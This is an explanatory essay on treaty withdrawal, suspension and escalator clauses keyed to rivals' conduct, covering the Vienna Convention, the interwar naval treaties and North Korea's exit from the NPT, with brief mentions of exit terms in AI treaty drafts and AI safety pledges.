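# Withdrawal and suspension clauses keyed to rivals' conduct in arms control and AI proposals

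## How international law lets a state stop observing a treaty

Arms control treaties limit the weapons that their members may build, test or deploy. They usually also set out how a member may stop observing those limits. Many allow this in response to a rival's conduct, such as when another member cheats or a country outside the treaty builds up its weapons, or when some other event endangers the state. Naval treaties had such clauses in the 1920s. By 2026, draft treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) also contained exit terms, and some companies had published AI safety pledges that become less strict if a competitor goes ahead without similar precautions.

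A government that gives up a weapon is counting on its rivals to give it up too. If they don't, and the treaty has no way out, the government must either break the treaty or stay weaker than its rivals, and few would sign on those terms. But if a state can leave whenever it likes, its promise is nearly worthless, because the others will go on preparing for the day it does. Drafters therefore have to allow withdrawal without making it too easy. Where the treaty's text leaves gaps, general international law fills them.

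Most of the law on when a state may stop observing a treaty is in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, in force since 1980. Article 26 sets out the basic rule, *pacta sunt servanda*, that a treaty binds its parties and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 42, a state may end, leave or suspend a treaty only in the ways that the treaty or the Convention provides. Some of the exit rules also bind states outside the Convention, because the International Court of Justice regards Articles 60 to 62 as in many respects a statement of customary law, which binds states through their general practice.

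### Ways of stopping, and reasons for it

A state can stop observing a treaty limit in four ways. *Withdrawal* is permanent and normally follows a notice period during which the treaty still binds the state. The United States withdrew from two nuclear arms treaties with Moscow: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, in 2002, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 (*United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*). *Suspension* temporarily halts some or all obligations while the treaty stays in force. A *countermeasure* can look identical, since inspectors stop arriving in either case, but the obligation still binds the state, which refuses to perform it in order to push a violator back into compliance. *Expiry* happens without any government having to make a decision or accuse another. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited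 the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, ran for ten years and allowed one extension, which took it to 5 February 2026 (Johnson 2025, *Sealing Pandora's Box*).

A state may want to stop observing a treaty for several reasons. Another party may have broken it. Another party may have complied and still become a threat, for instance by building a weapon the negotiators did not foresee. The threat may also come from a state outside the treaty, whose build-up breaches nothing because, under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. Or the government may simply want back the weapon it gave up, even though no other state has done anything. These reasons mix in practice, and a government that mainly wants the weapon has a motive to cite a rival's violations instead. General treaty law gives a real remedy when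 another party breaks the treaty but very little in the other cases, which is a large part of why arms treaties need their own withdrawal and suspension clauses.

### The Vienna Convention's rules

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO 1980), a state may leave a treaty as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Article 57 applies the same rule to suspension. Where a treaty has no exit terms, Article 56 presumes that no state may leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state leaving on either of those grounds must give at least twelve months' notice.

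Article 56 has no counterpart for suspension. If a treaty has a withdrawal clause but no suspension clause, as New START did, a party that wants only a pause must get its partner's consent or find a ground in the general law. Russia relied partly on Article 62 when it suspended New START in 2023, and the United States called the suspension illegal, as Johnson notes. Under Article 44, unless the treaty provides or the parties agree otherwise, a state can exercise a treaty's own right of withdrawal or suspension only for the whole treaty, so it cannot use that right to drop one limit and keep the rest.

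Article 60 deals with cheating, but only when it amounts to a *material breach*, which is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Whether a violation is material depends on the importance of the provision, not the size of the violation, so slightly exceeding a central limit could qualify while a long lapse in routine paperwork might not. If one party to a two-state treaty commits a material breach, the other may terminate the treaty or suspend all or part of it.

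The rules are tighter for treaties with more than two parties. The innocent parties may, by unanimous agreement, suspend or terminate the treaty, either between themselves and the violator or for everybody. A party specially affected by the breach may act by itself, but only to suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party may suspend its own obligations towards all parties if the treaty is of a kind where one material breach "radically changes the position of every party". An arms limit among several rivals seems to fit that description, since a state that keeps to its limit while one neighbour rearms is exposed whatever its other neighbours do. Even then, a party acting alone can only suspend its obligations. To leave permanently because of another party's breach, it needs the agreement of all the other innocent parties or a treaty clause that allows it to withdraw.

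A state that waits can also lose its right to invoke a breach. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, it loses this right if it knows the facts and then agrees that the treaty continues, or behaves as if it accepted this. The same rule applies to invoking a change of circumstances. This is a problem in arms control, because a government that has caught a rival cheating may have good reasons to keep the treaty going while it negotiates. Such a government would do well to reserve its rights in writing.

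Article 62, on *fundamental change of circumstances*, is the only one of these grounds that requires no wrongdoing. Its drafters phrased it negatively, so a state may not rely on such a change unless the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot invoke the article if its own breach caused the change. A state that can invoke it may suspend the treaty instead of withdrawing.

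A rival's rearmament does not fit these conditions well. States that sign an arms treaty foresee that rivals may rearm, and an exit clause for dangerous events is written proof that they did. Rearmament also leaves the extent of the obligation unchanged, since a state capped at 1,550 warheads must keep to the same limit after the rival's build-up as before, however much riskier complying has become. A state could answer that rough equality was the basis of its consent. That may well be true, but it satisfies only one of the conditions.

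Under Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that relies on one of the Convention's grounds must notify the other parties of what it proposes to do and why. It must then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If no party objects, it may go ahead. If one does, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. If they don't reach one within twelve months, Article 66 lets either side start conciliation through the UN Secretary-General, but the resulting recommendations are not binding. The Convention sends disputes to the International Court of Justice only when they concern peremptory norms, the few rules from which no treaty may depart. Article 67 requires the state to carry out the termination, withdrawal or suspension through a formal written instrument.

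Article 68 lets a state revoke its notice of withdrawal before the withdrawal takes effect, so the state can use the notice period to bargain. In May 2020 the United States announced, with six months' notice, that it would leave the Treaty on Open Skies, which lets members fly observation aircraft over one another's territory. It cited Russian violations, and according to *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies*, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo left open the possibility of rescinding the notice if Russia returned to full compliance.

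Under Article 70, the end of a treaty frees the parties from further performance but does not affect rights and obligations already created by performance, so a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. When one member leaves a multilateral treaty, the rest remain bound to each other. Suspension, unlike withdrawal, also requires the parties under Article 72 to refrain from acts "tending to obstruct the resumption" of the treaty. How much this forbids in an arms treaty is open to argument. A state that stops sending data can quickly start again, but deploying a new class of missile during the suspension would make resumption much harder.

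### Countermeasures

The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, set out the rules on countermeasures in 2001, and its commentary on *Countermeasures* clearly distinguishes them from suspension under Article 60. Suspension changes the obligation itself, so the state has nothing to perform while the suspension lasts. A state that takes a countermeasure is still bound by the obligation, but is excused from performing it because the other state acted unlawfully first.

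Any unlawful act that injures the state can justify a countermeasure, including a violation of some other treaty, whereas Article 60 requires a material breach of the treaty in question. But a countermeasure may be used only to induce the violator to stop and make good the damage. It must be proportionate to the injury, may not involve force, and must end when the violator complies. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. It should choose a reversible measure where it can. The commentary concedes that this is not always possible and gives an example close to arms control, in which a duty to give advance notice of an activity is of no value once the activity has taken place.

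Countermeasures also work poorly in treaties with many members, because they excuse non-performance only towards the violator. If a state owes the same limit to ten others and exceeds it in response to one member's violation, it wrongs the other nine, so Article 60 is the better tool. For a two-party treaty the choice is more open, and one advantage of a countermeasure is that even a minor violation can justify it. With either tool, a state that acts on a mistaken belief that its rival broke the law becomes a violator itself.

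### The Danube dams case

Courts have seldom tested these grounds. The fullest treatment is the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), which concerned dams, not weapons. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of locks and power stations on the Danube. Hungary stopped work on its part in 1989 and later abandoned it, citing danger to the environment and to Budapest's drinking water. Czechoslovakia responded with "Variant C", a substitute dam on its own territory, and began construction in November 1991. On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave six days' notice that it was terminating the treaty. In October 1992 the dam diverted 80 to 90 per cent of the river into Czechoslovakia's canal.

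The Court found that both states were in the wrong and that the treaty was still in force. It held by 14 votes to 1 that Hungary had no right to stop the works, and it held by 9 to 6 that Czechoslovakia had been entitled to begin building its substitute project, according to The Slovak Spectator's *The Hague duel* (1997).

Hungary's first defence was necessity, the plea that an unlawful act was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. The Court accepted that the environment was such an interest, but it held that the dangers were uncertain and that fear of a possible peril is not enough. Hungary also had other remedies, such as putting gravel into the riverbed or treating the water, even if they cost more. The Court added that a distant peril may count as imminent if a state can show that it is certain and inevitable. Even a successful plea of necessity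 only excuses a state's failure to perform. It does not end the treaty, and the duty to perform revives when the danger passes.

Hungary argued that circumstances had changed, citing the collapse of communism, a new economic system, weaker prospects of profit and better knowledge of the environment. The Court found these changes insufficient. It held that political conditions in 1977 were not closely enough tied to a treaty about electricity generation and flood control, and that the new environmental knowledge was not wholly unforeseen, particularly as the treaty had articles that let the parties adapt to it. The Court added that the plea applies only in exceptional cases.

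The ruling on breach matters most for states that watch a rival prepare to break a treaty. The Court held that building the substitute dam was only preparation, even though Hungary could see the work and had good reason to expect its neighbour to divert the river. The breach came with the diversion in October, so Hungary's notice in May was premature. Applied to arms control, a half-built missile factory would not entitle the other side to terminate for breach unless the treaty banned building it. Hungary had also weakened its case by breaking the treaty first. Czechoslovakia's plea of countermeasure failed too, because taking most of a shared river was out of proportion to the injury. The breaches by both sides did not end the treaty.

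The European Court of Justice was more lenient the following year in *Racke*, a case Müllerson (2001) describes in *The ABM Treaty*. It concerned a trade agreement between the European Economic Community and Yugoslavia. Either side could leave on six months' notice, but when war broke out in Yugoslavia, the Community suspended its concessions at once. The judges asked only whether the Community had made a manifest error in regarding the war as a radical change, and found that it had not. They also held that customary law does not contain the procedural steps of Article 65, whereas Hungary and Slovakia had agreed in The Hague that Articles 65 to 67 broadly reflect custom. An argument under Article 62 can therefore succeed, but this one depended on a war in the partner country and on judges who deferred to the Community's reading of events.

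### Who judges the trigger

Unlike both of these disputes, arms control disputes between great powers do not reach a court. Müllerson observes that the superpowers' agreements do not provide for an impartial judge and in principle could not. So the state that wants to stop observing a treaty initially decides for itself whether it has grounds to.

Many treaties expressly let a state judge for itself whether it may depart from its obligations. *If the State Considers* (Schill and Briese, 2009) calls such terms *self-judging clauses* and shows that their effect depends on a few words. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered a treaty between the United States and Nicaragua that permitted measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, and held that the Court could decide what was necessary. It contrasted this wording with Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs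 and Trade (GATT), the post-war trade treaty, which covers action that a state "considers necessary". The standard exit clause in arms treaties is self-judging, because it lets a party leave "if it decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

A self-judging withdrawal clause can still limit a state's discretion. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* quotes the legal scholar Schwelb, who accepted that each party interprets the clause for itself but insisted that it must do so in good faith, because the parties cannot have meant to abandon the rule that treaties must be kept (*pacta sunt servanda*). Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) likewise read the right to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as qualified, because a state must first decide that the events described in the clause have occurred and must state what they were.

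The United States has taken the opposite view. In 1985 it imposed a trade embargo on Nicaragua, called the Nicaraguan government's policies an "extraordinary threat" to American security, and maintained that no GATT panel could examine the claim. Other delegations found it implausible that a small country with few resources could pose such a threat. The panel's mandate barred it from ruling on the claim, but it asked how GATT members could prevent excessive use of the security exception if each state alone interpreted it.

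Scholars who agree that good faith sets a limit disagree about how strict it is. Suppose a large state leaves a missile treaty and gives a poor country's small rocket programme as its reason. Among the views that Schill and Briese collect from the trade debate, Hahn's would require only that the government honestly believe in the threat and not use the clause for a purpose that the treaty exists to prevent. Schloemann and Ohlhoff would also require the decision to be reasonable, which it is not if there is no real risk or if leaving would do nothing to reduce it. Cann would check whether the state reacted in the same way to other countries that posed a similar threat. Schill and Briese themselves favour the kind of review that national courts apply to government agencies, which mainly checks how the state reached its decision and does not weigh the decision itself.

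The honest-belief test is the easiest to defend from the wording but the hardest to apply, since governments do not publish their motives. Cann's comparison needs only public facts and would expose some pretexts. But all these tests need somebody with the authority to apply them. Where no court has jurisdiction, good faith works only through how the other parties react to a departing state's reasons. In *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, Ahlström looked for such an effect in the American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and North Korea's from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. He concluded that the duty to explain had not moderated either state, that neither gave persuasive reasons, and that neither had suffered for it. He was writing within months of the North Korean exit, too early to know its eventual consequences. Even so, a drafter who worries about pretexts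 would be unwise to rely on good faith alone.

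## Naval treaties that loosened when a rival built bigger ships, 1922–1939

A treaty can rely less on good faith if its limits rise, instead of members leaving, when a rival does something other governments can count, such as building new warships. The main naval powers tried this between the world wars. Their first treaty, in 1922, had no such clause, but the next two did.

### The Washington treaty and Japan's exit

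Five powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 to end a race in capital ships, meaning battleships and other large gun-armed warships. The treaty limited total replacement tonnage for capital ships to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922, in Foreign Relations of the United States). No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches.

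Under Article XXI, a party that thought a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security could call the others to a conference, but the limits would change only if all of them agreed. The article therefore did not allow a government worried about the navy of a country outside the treaty to exceed the limits on its own.

Article XXII let a party at war suspend almost all its obligations until the fighting ended, if it considered that the war affected its naval defence and notified the others. It still could not turn scrapped ships back into warships or take over warships that its yards were building for other countries. After a suspension, the remaining parties had to consult about temporary changes to the treaty, and if they failed to agree, any of them could suspend too.

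Article XXIII kept the Washington Naval Treaty in force until at least 31 December 1936. Any of the five parties could end the treaty for all of them by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason. The parties then had to meet in conference within a year of the notice.

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the last date on which it could still end the treaty in 1936. The formal note, which *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935) reprints, cites Article XXIII and gives no grounds. Ambassador Hirosi Saito explained separately, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, that Japan wanted to abolish the ratio system, which allowed it three tons for every five of America's or Britain's. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none would. Saito also denied that Japan intended any "naval aggrandisement".

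Japan wanted better terms than it had accepted in 1922, and the treaty let it leave for that reason. Japan accused nobody of cheating or of building too much. Norman Davis, who led the American delegation at the naval talks in London, advised against blaming Japan for something it had "a legal right to do" (*The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*). Secretary of State Cordell Hull pointed out that the limits still applied until the end of 1936, which left two years to negotiate (*Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, 1934). The powers met in London in 1935, but Japan withdrew from the conference.

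Japan could not end the ratios without ending the whole treaty. Its notice therefore also ended Article XIX, which froze fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands. Britain tried to save the freeze in 1936 through a separate agreement. In *Japan's Naval Threat* (1938), the New Zealand Herald argued that the freeze had been worth more to Japan than unlimited freedom to build capital ships. If that is right, having to end the whole treaty gave Japan a stronger reason to stay, but it left anyway.

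### The escalator clause of 1930

The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy signed the treaty but stayed out of Part III, which held the new tonnage limits. These limits applied only to the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan, so Britain accepted a ceiling while two Mediterranean navies remained free to build. The text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* allows the United States and the British Commonwealth 150,000 tons of destroyers each and Japan 105,500. Each of the three could have 52,700 tons of submarines.

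Article 21 was meant for that situation. A party could invoke it if, in its opinion, new construction by any power outside Part III materially affected its national security, even if that power had not broken a rule or passed a set tonnage. The party had to tell the other two how much more tonnage it needed, in which category of ship, and why. It could then go ahead without their consent or a waiting period. The other two could then raise their own limits in the same category by the same proportion, and they had to consult each other promptly through diplomatic channels.

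The proportional rule preserved the balance among the three parties, but it also let a local build-up affect other regions. If Italy built destroyers and Britain responded, Japan could add destroyers in the Pacific, where the Italian ships threatened nobody. The wording was also unclear about cruisers, which the treaty divided into two sub-categories by gun size. Diplomatic notes in 1930 settled that "category" meant "sub-category" in Article 19, on replacing old ships, but did not cover Article 21. American officials disagreed over whether a rival's extra light cruisers would entitle the United States to build heavy ones.

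### Old destroyers in 1936

Britain used the clause to keep old destroyers. The treaty's ceilings applied on 31 December 1936, the day the treaty expired, so Britain would have had to scrap its surplus destroyers just as the limit on them ended. In May 1936 the government told Parliament that it wanted to keep 40,000 tons above its 150,000-ton ceiling. According to Hansard (1936), the official record of debates, this meant 37 extra destroyers, all more than 12 years old.

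Britain first tried to negotiate permission to keep excess old destroyers. The United States replied that invoking Article 21 would be preferable and reserved the right to keep a proportionate excess of its own, as Hull reported in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*. Britain announced on 15 July that it would invoke the article, according to *Naval Strength*, a news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive. The United States then decided, "very reluctantly", to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers too, according to *Naval Treaty*, also in Papers Past.

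Japan's proportionate share was about 28,000 tons, since its destroyer limit was roughly 70 per cent of Britain's. It did not have enough old destroyers to fill that share. According to a report of its note in Papers Past, Japan announced that it would keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and make up most of the rest with 15,598 tons of submarines. But Article 21 allowed a matching increase only in the category that the first party had named, and Britain had named destroyers. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State* reports that the British were not much alarmed by some old submarines.

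The United States suggested that Japan invoke Article 21 itself for the submarines, and in December Japan agreed. Japan cited the needs of national defence "in the present international situation", as the *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* shows. The State Department accepted this and told the Japanese embassy that Japan could be the "sole judge" of whether its security required the extra tonnage, provided it used Article 21, the treaty's only method for raising the limits.

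Article 21's trigger was new construction by an outside power, but Japan's explanation did not mention any. The same month, Britain proposed to use the article again, to keep five old cruisers. The First Lord of the Admiralty told the Commons that no power would wish to scrap serviceable ships while the international situation was deteriorating, and that the United States had no objection (Hansard for 17 December). The parties enforced the clause's procedure without requiring its trigger. This did little harm, because the ships were old and the treaty had only weeks to run. In a treaty with years left, the same leniency would have let a party raise its limits whenever it felt less safe.

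### The 1936 treaty and its tighter clauses

The United States, Britain and France signed a second London treaty in March 1936, without Japan. The text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* limits the size and guns of individual ships and requires the parties to exchange their building plans each year. It does not cap any navy's total tonnage, so a party could build as many battleships as it liked if it announced them in advance and kept each one within 35,000 tons.

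The gun limit changed automatically. Article 4 set it at 14 inches, but it would rise to 16 if any party to the Washington treaty failed to accept the lower figure before the new treaty came into force or by 1 April 1937, whichever came first. According to a State Department telegram, the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union had all agreed to 14 inches by early 1937, with an exception for two Soviet ships. Japan refused, so the limit rose. Nobody had to prove what Japan was building, because the trigger was the lack of an agreement by a fixed date.

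Britain planned its King George V class, its first new battleships under the treaty, around the 14-inch gun limit, and the ships kept their 14-inch guns after the limit had risen. Navy General Board, a naval history site, describes the restriction as the main problem for the class.

Article 25 applied when a non-party authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the treaty's limits for capital ships, aircraft carriers or submarines. This trigger was more specific than the one in the 1930 treaty. Any party could then depart from the limits as far as it thought its national security required. The party departing had to tell the others exactly what it proposed and why, and all the parties had to consult on keeping departures to a minimum. After 90 days, unless they had agreed otherwise, every party could depart from the limits for the rest of the treaty's term.

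For other changes of circumstances, Article 26 gave a party a narrower right to depart from its declared building programme for the current year, after the same consultation and delay. Heavy building by another party within the treaty's limits was not grounds for doing so. Article 6 set a separate rule for cruisers. A party could resume building types that the treaty had paused if any power's cruiser construction, including another party's, materially affected its own security.

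### Japan's silence and the 45,000-ton limit

By early 1938 Britain, France and the United States were hearing that Japan was building battleships well over 35,000 tons. A question in the Commons mentioned 43,000 tons, and Time magazine gave 46,000. On 5 February the three governments asked Tokyo for information. In its note, printed in the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938), Britain asked for an answer by 20 February and said that without satisfactory assurances it would be "compelled to assume" that Japan was building or had authorised ships beyond the limits. Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told Parliament that Japan had refused on 12 February to give the information or assurances (Hansard, 1938).

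Article 25 required an actual oversized ship, but the parties had only reports and Japan's refusal to disclose its plans. Hull told the London embassy in March that using the article was "open to serious objection" because there was "no completely convincing evidence" of such a ship. In his telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938), he attributed the threat to American security to Japan's refusal. He thought Article 26 was a safer legal basis. Yet on its face that article released a party only from its declared programme, not from the size limit, so it is hard to see how it could have justified a larger battleship.

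Hull gave way on the article but wanted the reason worded carefully. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he proposed saying that Japan's refusal left the parties no choice but to accept the reports. Britain's note invoking the clause, published at the start of April, also relied on the reports and Japan's refusal to give assurances (Papers Past's *Navy Strength*). The parties thus treated Japan's silence as sufficient evidence. They were right about Japan, which in November 1937 had laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship that displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns.

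The consultations in London were mostly about whether to have a new limit at all. The United States wanted no limit. France feared that without one, its continental neighbours would build larger ships and the competition would spread to smaller types. Britain had parallel naval agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union and needed a figure to give them. According to *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*, British officials argued that any reasonable ceiling, even a high one, was better than none.

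On 30 June 1938 the three parties signed a protocol that raised the limit for battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. The British government told Parliament that this was more than it had wanted but the lowest figure the parties could agree on (Hansard for that day). It added that it did not intend to build above 40,000 tons for now and hoped other European powers would do the same. Germany signed a similar protocol that day, and the Soviet Union followed on 6 July. Italy, which had not signed the 1936 treaty, acceded to the main protocol in December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

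### What the escalator could and could not do

Japan's 1934 notice had ended every Washington limit for every party. The escalator clause let the parties change one figure in 1938 and keep the rest of the treaty, including the exchange of building plans. It also gave Britain and France a procedure for persuading the United States to accept a ceiling it did not want. If withdrawal had been the only remedy, the United States could have left and built without limit, and Britain would have found it harder to hold Germany and the Soviet Union to any figure.

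But the parties could only respond to what Japan had already decided to do. They acted months after Japan had laid down the *Yamato*, without knowing how large the ship was, and the new limit they negotiated among themselves was more than 15,000 tons below its displacement. The prospect of a matching increase did not restrain Japan either. In April, *The Times* of London saw a "bare possibility" that the three-month wait would make larger ships unnecessary (Papers Past's *Naval Expansion*), but Japan had already refused to give assurances when the three governments warned it in February.

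The two London treaties show how hard it is to define the trigger for an escalator clause. The loose wording of 1930 worked smoothly, but the parties accepted reasons that had little to do with an outsider's new ships. The 1936 wording was harder to abuse, but a non-party could obstruct it by withholding information it had no duty to share. An escalator clause in an AI treaty would have the same problem. Treating silence as proof solves it but gives an easy excuse to a party that already wants to build. A fixed date, as in the gun clause, avoids the question of proof, but it works only when the trigger is a rival's refusal to join, not what the rival builds.

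The 1936 treaty was due to run until the end of 1942. Britain used Article 24, the wartime clause, to suspend all its obligations under the treaty on 3 September 1939, the day it went to war with Germany (State Department note, 1939).

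## The supreme-interests clause and North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The party doesn't need evidence of a rival's conduct, whereas in 1938 Britain, France and the United States had to decide whether they had enough evidence that Japan was building oversized battleships. Many later arms control treaties include this supreme-interests clause. The United States cited it in 2001 when it announced that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and some draft AI treaties borrow it.

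### A clause written around China

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated in Moscow, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005) explains how the test ban's withdrawal clause came about. After the test ban, George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev helped negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Bunn for the Americans and Timerbaev for the Soviets.

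The British and American delegations arrived with a draft that listed specific triggers for withdrawal. A party could leave if another party had not fulfilled its obligations, or if a non-party conducted nuclear explosions that might jeopardize the withdrawing party's national security. A party that wanted to leave could also ask for a conference of all the parties to assess the situation.

The trigger for non-parties was mainly about China, which was working on a bomb and which nobody expected to sign. Ratification required the Senate's consent, and some senators might have insisted that the United States be free to resume testing if China began. China tested in the atmosphere in October 1964. France, which had been testing since 1960, also stayed outside the treaty, but Bunn and Timerbaev mention only China.

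Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, held that any country could escape treaty obligations that had become contrary to its supreme national interests. He was willing to mention events that might compel a party to leave, but he wanted the clause to rest on national sovereignty rather than on a violation. He also opposed any wording that might suggest to China that the drafters had its future conduct in mind. The compromise was the phrase "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty".

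The vaguer wording won for diplomatic reasons. It let the Americans withdraw if China tested a nuclear weapon, as they needed, but also in many other circumstances they had not asked for. The final clause omitted the proposed conference. As printed in Hansard (1963), it requires three months' notice to the other parties but no explanation. Bunn and Timerbaev say at one point that it required a statement of reasons, but later say, correctly, that it did not.

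### Article X phrase by phrase

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons, although Article VI commits them to pursue disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept *safeguards*, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, the treaty affirms their right to civilian nuclear energy. The United States and the Soviet Union based its withdrawal clause, Article X(1), on the 1963 wording.

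The article begins by giving each party, "in exercising its national sovereignty", the right to withdraw. At the treaty's 2005 review conference, the United States called withdrawal a sovereign right, apparently meaning that a state could leave for any reason. Bunn and Timerbaev object that this reading contradicts what American negotiators said in the 1960s.

The words "if it decides" let each party judge for itself whether it has grounds to withdraw. Egypt argued in 1966 that withdrawal should depend on another party's violation, or on some country supplying nuclear weapons to another, rather than on a party's absolute discretion. Brazil wanted to make leaving easier by listing more reasons for withdrawal, but found little support. Neither proposal changed the American and Soviet wording.

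The treaty does not define "extraordinary events". Evans (2021), in *Going, Going, Gone?*, discusses a proposal to count only events that the parties could not foresee or thought highly unlikely. That would bring the clause close to the Vienna Convention's strict rule on changed circumstances. Evans rejects the proposal because many governments said during the negotiations that a foreseeable event, another party's non-compliance, could justify leaving, particularly if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. An event must still be out of the ordinary, so routine friction between states should not qualify.

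The events must also be "related to the subject matter of this Treaty". Nuclear threats and a neighbour's weapons programme clearly meet this test. But Evans points out that the NPT also exists to reduce conflict between states, so one could argue that almost any serious security threat is related to it. On that reading, the phrase might exclude only economic or diplomatic quarrels.

The events must also "have jeopardized" the state's supreme interests already, so a government that fears what a rival may do next year will find it harder to fit its case to this wording than one whose rival has acted. The treaty also leaves "supreme interests" undefined, although lawyers generally take the phrase to mean national security.

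The NPT's drafters based its withdrawal clause on the 1963 clause, but added that the notice must go to the UN Security Council as well as to the other parties, and that it must state the events behind the withdrawal. Brazil objected that the Council's job was to keep the peace, not to take part in the procedure for leaving treaties. The American delegate replied that the Council ought to discuss a situation that could affect international security. The Soviet delegate wanted the explanation to come from the departing state itself.

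Bunn and Timerbaev conclude that the UN Security Council may delay or prevent a withdrawal, or attach conditions to it, if the Council finds a threat to the peace. This power comes from the UN Charter, so the Council would have it even if Article X did not mention the Council. Article X gives the Council a warning, an explanation and three months to act. A decision still needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States.

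The three-month notice period is short given how much a member may be able to do toward building a bomb before it gives notice. Article II prohibits the "manufacture" of nuclear weapons. Evans takes this to cover building a weapon or, at most, its key components, but not enriching uranium or doing early design work. Some lawyers read the ban more broadly. If Evans is right, a state could come fairly close to a bomb without breaking Article II, then announce its withdrawal. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state remains a party to the NPT, so inspections under it would stop when the notice period ended.

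Later treaties kept the NPT's trigger for withdrawal but changed the procedure slightly. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 copied the NPT's terms in its Article XIII, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 copied them with small changes in its Article XVI. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, doubled the notice period (Federation of American Scientists, *Article IX*).

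| Treaty | Notice period | Who must receive the notice | Statement of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | 3 months | Other parties | Not required |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | Other parties, Security Council | Required |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | Other parties, Security Council | Required |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 90 days | Other parties, the treaty's Executive Council, the depositary, Security Council | Required |
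| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 6 months | Other parties, the treaty's Executive Council, the depositary, Security Council | Required |

A state can invoke a supreme-interests clause over something other than a rival's conduct. In August 1995, during negotiations on the comprehensive test ban, President Bill Clinton said he would be prepared to use the treaty's supreme-interests clause if his officials could no longer certify the safety or reliability of a type of warhead critical to American deterrence. The triggers listed in the British and American draft of 1963 would not obviously have covered such a problem, which would arise entirely within the American arsenal.

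### North Korea's notice of 1993

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but refused safeguards until 1992. IAEA inspectors then found evidence that it had probably separated more plutonium than it had reported, and they asked to see other nearby sites. North Korea refused, and the IAEA's Board of Governors backed the inspectors.

On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was withdrawing from the treaty. Bunn and Timerbaev report that it justified the withdrawal by citing Team Spirit, a joint American and South Korean military exercise that it called threatening, and a "lack of impartiality" among the inspectors. North Korea did not offer to allow any inspections during the notice period.

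Bunn and Timerbaev find neither ground adequate. The two allies had held such exercises many times, so this one was hardly extraordinary, and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. The broad reading of "subject matter" would give North Korea's objection to the exercise some support, since an exercise by a hostile nuclear power next door is at least a security matter. The complaint about the inspectors is harder to defend. The treaty requires inspections, and North Korea complained just as the inspectors were about to find out whether it had cheated. If such a complaint is enough, any member whose violations are about to be discovered can treat the investigation as the emergency that justifies leaving.

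In May the Security Council adopted Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to reconsider and to let the inspectors in. The United States wanted more, but China would not agree to compel North Korea to stay and preferred that Washington negotiate. North Korea rejected the Council's call, and the Council did nothing further.

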